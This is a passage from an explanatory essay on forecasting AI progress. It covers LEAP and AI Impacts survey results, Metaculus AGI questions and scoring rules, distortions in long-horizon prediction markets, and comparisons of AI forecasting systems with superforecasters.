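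That second reading came from Wave 8, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) also reports the panel's dates for AGI, under a much more exact definition than TechCast ever used. The system must be commercially available and cost at most five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 percent of the economically useful non-physical tasks.

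The median expert's date was 2050 and the median superforecaster's was 2047, but both dates assume that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median panelist gave that an 80 percent chance. Without that assumption, the experts' date is later. An overall chance of 50 percent requires a conditional chance of 62.5 percent (0.5 ÷ 0.8). The experts' conditional chance was 50 percent by 2050 and 75 percent by 2065, and a straight line between those points reaches 62.5 percent in about 2057.

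A footnote in the institute's post also defines AGI as beating "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is a stricter test than the 90th percentile. If panelists had both versions in mind, some of their disagreement about dates may be about the definition.

### The dispute over the 23 percent

An earlier question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops cures for cancer on its own. *Introducing LEAP*, a post that announced the panel, reported that the average expert saw a 23 percent chance of rapid progress. A reader who checked the full report objected that the experts had answered a different question. They had been asked to estimate what share of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as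 the best match for what had happened.

The two quantities can be far apart. An expert might see a 10 percent chance of rapid progress, and expect 90 percent of panelists to recognize it if it happens and 15 percent to call progress rapid even if it is slower. The expected share is then 0.1 × 90 + 0.9 × 15, or 22.5 percent, more than twice the expert's probability of rapid progress. The share and the probability are sure to match only if the whole panel would agree about what had happened.

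The institute corrected its description, but the original version had spread. Wladawsky-Berger's (2025) summary of the panel's findings repeated the 23 percent as the chance of the scenario itself. The AGI question in Wave 8 also relies on the panel's future opinion, but it avoids the confusion by having panelists estimate the probability that a majority will agree, which either happens or doesn't.

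### Experts and superforecasters against events

The Forecasting Research Institute had already tested experts against superforecasters in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together 169 people between June and October 2022 and rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. By mid-2025, 38 of the near-term questions had been settled. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall and that both clearly beat educated members of the public. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology and underestimated progress in AI.

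Both experts and superforecasters underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI achieved a gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. Experts had given this an 8.6 percent chance, and superforecasters 2.3 percent. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) records that Google DeepMind's system scored 35 points out of 42. Both groups also underestimated AI's performance on benchmarks. Experts gave a 21.4 percent chance to the result AI achieved on MATH, a set of competition problems, and superforecasters gave 9.3 percent. Their respective figures were 25 and 7.2 percent for MMLU, which tests knowledge across many subjects, and 43.5 and 20.1 percent for QuALITY, which tests the understanding of long texts.

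Participants in the tournament exchanged reasons, which is the main element of a Delphi study, and the tournament rewarded accuracy, but the forecasts for AI were still too low. This supports the suspicion that feedback cannot correct an assumption nearly everyone shares.

LEAP's forecasts are newer, and few have come due. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares some of them with events up to October 2026. Benjamin Todd sits on the panel and also scored his own forecasts, which he says were more bullish than most.

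| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026, well above the panel's average | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most panelists: about 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Passed 3 hours in spring 2026 |
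| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most panelists: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Effect on GDP and employment | Most forecasters: no large effect yet | No large effect yet |

Todd's choice of questions somewhat favors his thesis, since benchmarks with fast-rising scores make the most striking examples, but the forecasts for them missed by too much to dismiss. The third row shows how quickly a forecast can become outdated. Panelists made it in Wave 8, and a new model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed. Todd attributes his own errors partly to uncertainty in early 2025 about whether the previous year's faster progress would last. He often forecast a rate between the fast trend and the slower one before it, but the fast trend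 continued.

The forecasters correctly expected AI to improve without much visible effect on economic output or jobs in the first years. They may have been right that companies take a long time to reorganize work around a new tool. A forecaster who correctly predicted the benchmark scores but assumed equally fast effects on employment would have done worse.

In Todd's ranking, superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most, experts did better, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. He suggests reading "six months" from a company leader as six to 18 months. AI Forecast Ledger, which grades prominent public predictions, has harsher results. It had settled five predictions by September 2026, and only the one about an olympiad gold was a hit. The misses included forecasts that AI would write 90 percent of code and that it would be smarter than any human by the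 end of 2025. Some of the difference comes from the scoring, because the ledger counts a prediction that comes true a year late as a miss, while by Todd's standard it is fairly good.

The gap between experts and superforecasters has narrowed since 2022 and in places has reversed. In Wave 8 the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80 percent of the time by 2028, and the median expert by 2030. Superforecasters also gave an earlier date for AGI, but they remained more doubtful that progress would suddenly accelerate. In a pilot study described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, experts on AI forecasting gave a median 20 percent chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it made in the six from 2018 to 2024. Superforecasters gave 8 percent, rising to 18 percent if AI came to outperform human researchers on month-long projects.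 METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed, but this is less than the threefold acceleration in the study, and the estimate covers only one company.

### The Millennium Prize question

The largest miss concerns mathematics. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each for solutions to seven famous problems. In the 2023 survey, the researchers' combined forecast gave AI an even chance of being able to solve a problem of this rank within 27 years, or by about 2050. The forecast date for installing the wiring in a new house was ten years earlier. According to Todd, the median for the mathematics question in the December 2024 survey was about 2054, so the forecast moved later while AI was improving.

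On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that he had found it with Claude, the company's AI. The proof was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Todd had reported in October that AI seemed to have solved another of the seven problems in September, though nobody had formally validated that result yet. Researchers had expected to wait about 29 years, but even counting only the Riemann proof, the wait was less than two.

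A 50 percent date of 2054 leaves some chance for every earlier year, so one early event does not refute it. The 2023 curve for high-level machine intelligence reached 10 percent after four years and 50 percent after 24. If the mathematics curve had a similar shape, it reached 10 percent only after almost five years, so the researchers collectively gave well under 10 percent to an event this early. Mowshowitz, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until Claude pulled far ahead near the end. A strict judge could object that Claude had help, but a respondent who expected AI to need until 2054 was hardly expecting a proof in 2026 even with a mathematician's guidance.

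LEAP's experts came closer. In 2025 Murphy and colleagues found a median 60 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. The most confident quarter of experts gave 81 percent and the least confident quarter gave 30 percent. Helping is easier than solving a problem unaided, which explains part of the difference from 2054. The Riemann proof resolves the question as yes, so the 60 percent forecast gets a respectable Brier score of 0.16. That score makes the panel look more accurate than it was, because the proof arrived 14 years before the deadline. A question with a nearer deadline would have been a better test. Todd, who was more optimistic about mathematics than most of the panel, gave only a 7 percent chance by the end of 2027.

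### How the surveys differ from TechCast

AI Impacts chooses experts who have published at one of six venues, a criterion anyone can check, whereas the National Research Council could not find out how people joined TechCast's panel. The drawback is that this criterion selects people who know how AI works, but the survey asks them when machines will replace surgeons and truck drivers. TechCast at least briefed its panel on the market, and LEAP includes economists.

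The difference in disclosure is larger. AI Impacts publishes its full questions and anonymized answers, so an outsider can fit the curves differently and see whether the forecast dates change. LEAP publishes its questions and forecasts, along with an analysis of the panelists' reasons. The reader who challenged the 23 percent could do so only because the wording was public. A similar error in a TechCast summary could have gone unnoticed for years, since TechCast published little besides the combined result.

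The Forecasting Research Institute scored its tournament three years later and reported that participants had underestimated AI. TechCast claimed a three-year margin of error without listing the forecasts behind it. The AI Impacts surveys are harder to score because a task counts as feasible if a leading lab could do it within a year "if they chose to." An AI proof of a famous theorem shows that the task is feasible, but if no robot has wired a house, the reason may be that no lab has tried.

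## Metaculus, prediction markets and AI forecasters

The physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin created Metaculus, which takes numerical forecasts from anyone who signs up and scores them when the outcome is clear. Forecasters can read in advance what will count as a yes answer to a question.

### How a Metaculus question works

Any Metaculus user can propose a question, and moderators choose the best and edit them. Each question depends on its resolution criteria, which Metaculus compares to a legal contract. A question about the United States' score in a particular freedom report for 2050 is specific enough, but "When will the United States collapse?" is too vague. Some questions have yes-or-no answers. For questions about a number or a date, forecasters assign probabilities across the full range of possible answers, whereas a TechCast expert gives a single year.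 Only administrators can resolve a question. They mark it ambiguous if reports conflict about what happened, and annul it if events overturn one of its assumptions. Nobody receives a score in either case.

Forecasters can update their forecasts at any time, and each forecast stands until they change it. Metaculus combines the forecasts into a Community Prediction, a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. This median beats most individual forecasters, so a newcomer could do well by copying it. Metaculus therefore hides it at first on many tournament questions, which also keeps early forecasts independent, unlike those in a Real-Time Delphi.

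A Brier score can average the squared errors of any number of forecasts. Suppose a forecaster gives 80 percent to an event that happens, 30 percent to one that doesn't, and 60 percent to another that doesn't. The squared errors are 0.04, 0.09 and 0.36, which average about 0.16. A forecaster who said 50 percent every time would have scored 0.25.

The Brier score is "proper," meaning that forecasters do best on average by stating what they believe. One sensible-looking rule that lacks this property, considered in Metaculus's *Scores FAQ*, awards points equal to the probability placed on the outcome that occurs. On whether a fair die will show a six, an honest forecast of 17 percent would score 0.72 on average under this rule, but a dishonest 5 percent would score 0.80.

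Metaculus bases its scores on the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to the actual outcome. This rule is also proper, but it penalizes false certainty much more than the Brier score does. Moving from 99 to 99.9 percent gains 0.009 if the forecast is right and loses 2.3 if it is wrong, while the Brier score for the wrong forecast worsens only from 0.98 to just under 1. Metaculus also averages each score over the life of the question, so people who were right early earn more than people who joined in the last week.

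### Mean, median and extremized average

Suppose three people give an event chances of 60, 70 and 95 percent.

| Method | Combined forecast | Brier score if it happens | Brier score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| Mean | 75% | 0.06 | 0.56 |
| Extremized average | 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |

The mean is higher than the median because the third person is so confident. An extremized average pushes the mean away from 50 percent. One way is to convert 75 percent to odds of 3 to 1, square them to get 9 to 1, and convert back to get 90 percent. The reasoning is that people who know only part of the evidence stay cautious, so if each of the three knows a different part, together they have grounds for more confidence than any has alone. If they all read the same article, they don't have those grounds, and 90 percent is too high.

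In 2023, Metaculus staff reviewed 64 resolved yes-or-no questions about AI. The Community Prediction had a Brier score of 0.207, where lower is better. A second forecast, which makes the crowd's predictions more extreme and gives more weight to people with good records, scored 0.182. On 88 questions about numbers and dates, the Community Prediction did slightly better, scoring 0.096 against 0.103 on a comparable measure. The crowd had been overconfident on the questions it got most wrong, and making its predictions more extreme made that worse.

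The yes-or-no record's Brier score of 0.207 is only modestly better than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always answering 50 percent. Critics had called the record close to chance, which is too harsh because some questions are simply uncertain. Even a forecaster who gives 70 percent to events that happen 70 percent of the time scores 0.21.

### The two AGI questions

Quoted Metaculus dates for AGI usually come from one of two questions, both of which require a single system to pass every test. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, which a user named Anthony opened in January 2020, has the easier tests. The system must pass a text-only Turing test, resolve ambiguous pronouns with 90 percent accuracy, match a 75th-percentile student on the SAT's mathematics section, and explore all 24 rooms of the 1980s video game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play.

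Metaculus's *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) requires more. Its Turing test lasts two hours, includes images and audio, and has judges who try to expose the machine. The system must also do well on MMLU and on a set of programming problems, and have enough robotic skill to assemble a detailed model car from instructions.

The median date for weakly general AI once moved from October 2042 to January 2026 in about a year, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. The table adds later medians, some from Longterm Wiki's copies of the question page. The 2020 figure comes from *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice.

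| Reading taken | Weakly general AI | General AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | | About 50 years away | 80,000 Hours |
| December 2024 | December 2026 | | Metaculus |
| February 2025 | | April 2030 | Metaculus |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | | Metaculus |
| February 2026 | | April 2033 | Longterm Wiki |
| March 2026 | | September 2032 | Longterm Wiki |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | | Metaculus |
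| Second half of 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | Metaculus |

The latest forecasts still cover a wide range of dates. The middle 50% of the probability falls between September 2026 and November 2029 for weakly general AI, and between March 2028 and October 2036 for general AI.

Between December 2024 and June 2026, the median forecast date for weakly general AI moved back by about 18 months, so it stayed about two years away. The criteria may explain the delay, since AI companies have little reason to test a single system on both an old video game and a set of pronoun puzzles and publish the results. A loss of faith in the technology is an unlikely explanation, because AI was improving faster than most panels expected.

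Robotics probably makes the median date for "general" AI later. A third question, with 357 forecasters, has a median of 28 months between weakly general AI and superintelligence. Counting from September 2027, that puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the median for "general" AI. Medians from different groups can't strictly be added, but the order makes sense if forecasters expect software to get far ahead of robots.

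80,000 Hours argues that the general AI criteria are too strict because they require robotic skills that a system wouldn't need for remote work or scientific research. It also argues that they are too loose because they don't test whether a system can carry out long projects or produce new scientific ideas. A system could meet all the criteria and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

80,000 Hours also thinks the participants are unusually interested in AI. Forecasts from other groups using the same definition of AGI suggest that this interest could affect the results. In 2022, 33 superforecasters gave a 25 percent chance of AGI by the late 2040s. In 2023, Samotsvety, a group of superforecasters who had followed AI much more closely, gave about 28 percent by 2030. ChatGPT came out between the two forecasts, so interest in AI can't account for the whole gap. Interest in AI doesn't necessarily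 make forecasts worse either, since ordinary superforecasters went on to underestimate AI progress.

A less familiar weakness is that Metaculus's scoring gives forecasters little reason, beyond interest in the subject, to forecast carefully on the general AI question. Metaculus averages scores over a question's whole scheduled life and counts zero for any time left after an early resolution. This stops people from gaming questions that can resolve early only as a yes. But this question is due to close in December 2199, so if the system appeared in November 2030, forecasters would earn points for only about 10 of the 179 years, or less than 6 percent of the usual score.

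### How a market price becomes a probability

Prediction markets reward accuracy with money. A share in an event pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Someone who thinks the chance is 70 percent expects to gain 10 cents a share by buying at 60 cents. Buyers push the price up, and sellers who think it is too high push it down. The price at which buying and selling balance is roughly the traders' combined estimate of the probability.

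A prediction market's price only roughly reflects traders' average belief because traders who bet more money have more influence on it. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) summarizes a dispute among economists about this relationship. Under one common assumption about attitudes to risk, the price equals the average belief weighted by each trader's budget. Under another, the price only narrows the range in which the average belief could lie.

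Prediction markets have more serious trouble with distant events. Maresca considers a share that costs 50 cents and pays $1 if an event happens, when the event's true chance is 60 percent. A buyer expects to gain 10 cents whether the market pays out tomorrow or in five years. Over five years, 50 cents in a bond yielding 4 percent earns almost 11 cents with far less risk, so a well-informed trader has good reason not to buy the share.

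The cost of waiting also distorts prices, because the two sides of a bet tie up different amounts of money. Suppose a share that pays $1 if AGI arrives by 2031 costs 10 cents. A trader who puts the chance at 15 percent risks 10 cents for an expected gain of 5 cents, a return of 50 percent. A trader who puts it at 5 percent must risk 90 cents betting against AGI for the same expected gain, a return of under 6 percent, and would do better with the bond. With fewer sellers, the price rises. The reverse happens to shares in likely events, so long-term prices tend to be too close to 50 percent.

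The size of the distortion is disputed. Maresca cites a study of 1,787 markets on Intrade, a former betting exchange, that put it at 4.7 to 10.9 percentage points. Maresca's own simulation, in which language models did the trading, found only 0.72 points when the wait grew from four days to two years. Participation fell much more, from 75 percent of traders' wealth in the four-day market to 17 percent in the two-year one. Paying interest on open positions raised participation in the two-year market to 62 percent and removed about five-sixths of the accuracy loss. Kalshi and Polymarket, the two largest prediction markets, now pay such interest. However, language models may trade more rationally than people, and two years is short for an AGI question.

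Interest doesn't help traders who expect AGI to cause a catastrophe or make money much less useful, because they gain little from a winning bet on it. The price will therefore tend to leave out the views of those who expect the most drastic change. Metaculus has a similar problem even without money. Its forecasters give a 1 percent chance that humans will be extinct five years after AGI, but someone who said 99 percent could never be rewarded for being right, because they would be dead.

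Thinly traded markets are easy to find. Manifold's play-money market *When will the first general AI system be devised* uses the Metaculus criteria but had attracted only 23 traders, compared with about 1,900 forecasters on Metaculus. Its expected year was 2036, later than 2030 partly because an expected year is a mean, and a few very late dates make it later.

### Polls against markets

Atanasov and colleagues (2017) ran the best direct test of the two methods in *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*. They randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to trade in a market or to state probabilities in a "prediction poll," alone or in a team. All forecast the same 261 geopolitical events over two seasons. According to Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*, each season lasted ten months, teams had up to 15 members, and the researchers left out superforecasters,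 who worked separately.

The market beat the simple mean of the poll forecasts in both seasons. The team polls beat the market once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and accurate forecasters and corrected for under- or overconfidence. Atanasov put the reduction in error at 10 to 20 percent in Scientific American's *The Best Bet in Crowd Prediction*. The advantage was largest at the start of long-running questions, when markets should be weakest.

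Plain averaging, which TechCast appears to use, was less accurate than the market, so the statistical method used to combine forecasts made the difference. About twenty resolved questions per person were enough to identify the better forecasters. People who updated often and in small steps tended to be more accurate, but people who rated themselves experts on a topic were not reliably more accurate. This is a concern for any panel that recruits by field and asks members how confident they are.

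The experiment does not rule out a role for markets. Atanasov noted that nobody had tested whether large real-money stakes and thousands of traders would improve them. Also, a panel forecasting AGI cannot weight its members by their accuracy on twenty resolved AGI questions, because it does not have that many.

### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now answer the same kinds of questions. A leading system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for current information and filters what it finds. Several models then make forecasts, and another reviews their reasoning and gives the final probability.

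Cassi's system topped the July 2026 rankings on ForecastBench, a continuing test that draws half its questions from data series such as share prices and half from forecasting platforms and markets. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the median superforecaster on the market questions. The institute added that the data were more consistent with parity than with an AI lead, and that its comparison with people grows less reliable over time.

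Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, pressed that last point in *Not So Fast*. It objected that the human forecasts dated from July 2024 and came from individuals who worked mostly alone and did little updating. Superforecasters normally discuss and revise their forecasts, and teams do better than individuals. The criticism is sound, and it means that AI has caught up with a weaker version of what superforecasters do. The institute planned a new round of human forecasts for fall 2026.

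Good Judgment also suspected copying, because participants can see a recent market price for each market question. Forecasts from GPT-4.5, an older model, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, compared 527 sets of forecasts with the prices the forecasters had seen and found that 442 were significantly worse. None was clearly better after correcting for the number of tests, though Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came closest. Copying therefore can't easily explain Cassi's rank, but seeing the prices helps weaker systems a great deal. ForecastBench's own test models scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, on a scale where always saying 50 percent scores 50.

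Metaculus runs a cleaner comparison in its FutureEval contests, where ten professional forecasters and a large field of bots answer the same new questions, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. The bots can't see the professionals' answers. Metaculus then compares the ten professionals, combined as a team, with a team of the ten best bots. From mid-2024 to mid-2025, the bot team trailed by 9 to 20 points a question. Wilson (2026) reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that it trailed by 1.25 points in the spring 2026 contest and by 0.26 in the summer.

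On a yes-or-no question, a 20-point deficit is like giving the right answer a 50 percent chance when the professionals give it 61 percent. A deficit of 0.26 points is like giving it 70 percent when they give it 70.2 percent. The summer result has a p-value of 0.935, so if the two teams were equally skilled, luck alone would produce a gap at least this large about 94 times in 100. That doesn't prove they are equal, but the large human lead of 2025 has gone, although people still took the top four individual places.

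The cost of a human panel is now harder to justify for short-term questions. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimates that hiring a team of superforecasters takes weeks and thousands of dollars. The superforecaster de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, writes that an AI can do a week of his research in half an hour. He works with an AI forecasting company, but a year earlier he argued that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

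Large panels of ordinary members seem the hardest to justify. Wilson found that a team of all 274 bots scored 12 points below the professionals, far worse than the best ten, and there is no obvious reason adding weak human forecasters would work better. Small groups of proven forecasters are still competitive, and weaker AI systems rely on prices that human traders help set. People also have to decide which questions are worth answering and write criteria for them.

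### Why AI progress is harder to forecast

None of these contests shows that the winners can forecast AI. Alexander calls AI "a forecasting anomaly" because methods that work elsewhere seem to fail there. In summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. AI did solve one, so their forecast has a Brier score of 0.90.

One likely cause is forecasters' habit of favoring the status quo. Metaculus's standard instructions for its own bots include the advice that "good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo outcome" because the world usually changes slowly. This mostly works for elections and interest rates, but it has not worked for AI. Metaculus gives an example from a question about how its bots would place in one of its quarterly contests. The professionals saw that two of the bots ranked 277th and 299th, so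 they put the chance of success at 0.7 percent. The bots put it at 81 percent because they assumed that AI was getting better, and they were right, partly because they couldn't find their current rank.

The other difficulty is limited feedback. A forecaster who misjudges an election finds out within months and can adjust, but the AGI questions opened in 2020 and have not yet resolved. Shorter-term AI questions do resolve, but like Kurzweil's predictions, many depend on a single trend, in this case the overall pace of AI progress. Fifty such questions therefore test a forecaster much less thoroughly than fifty unrelated ones, so a run of hits or misses should be interpreted with equal caution.
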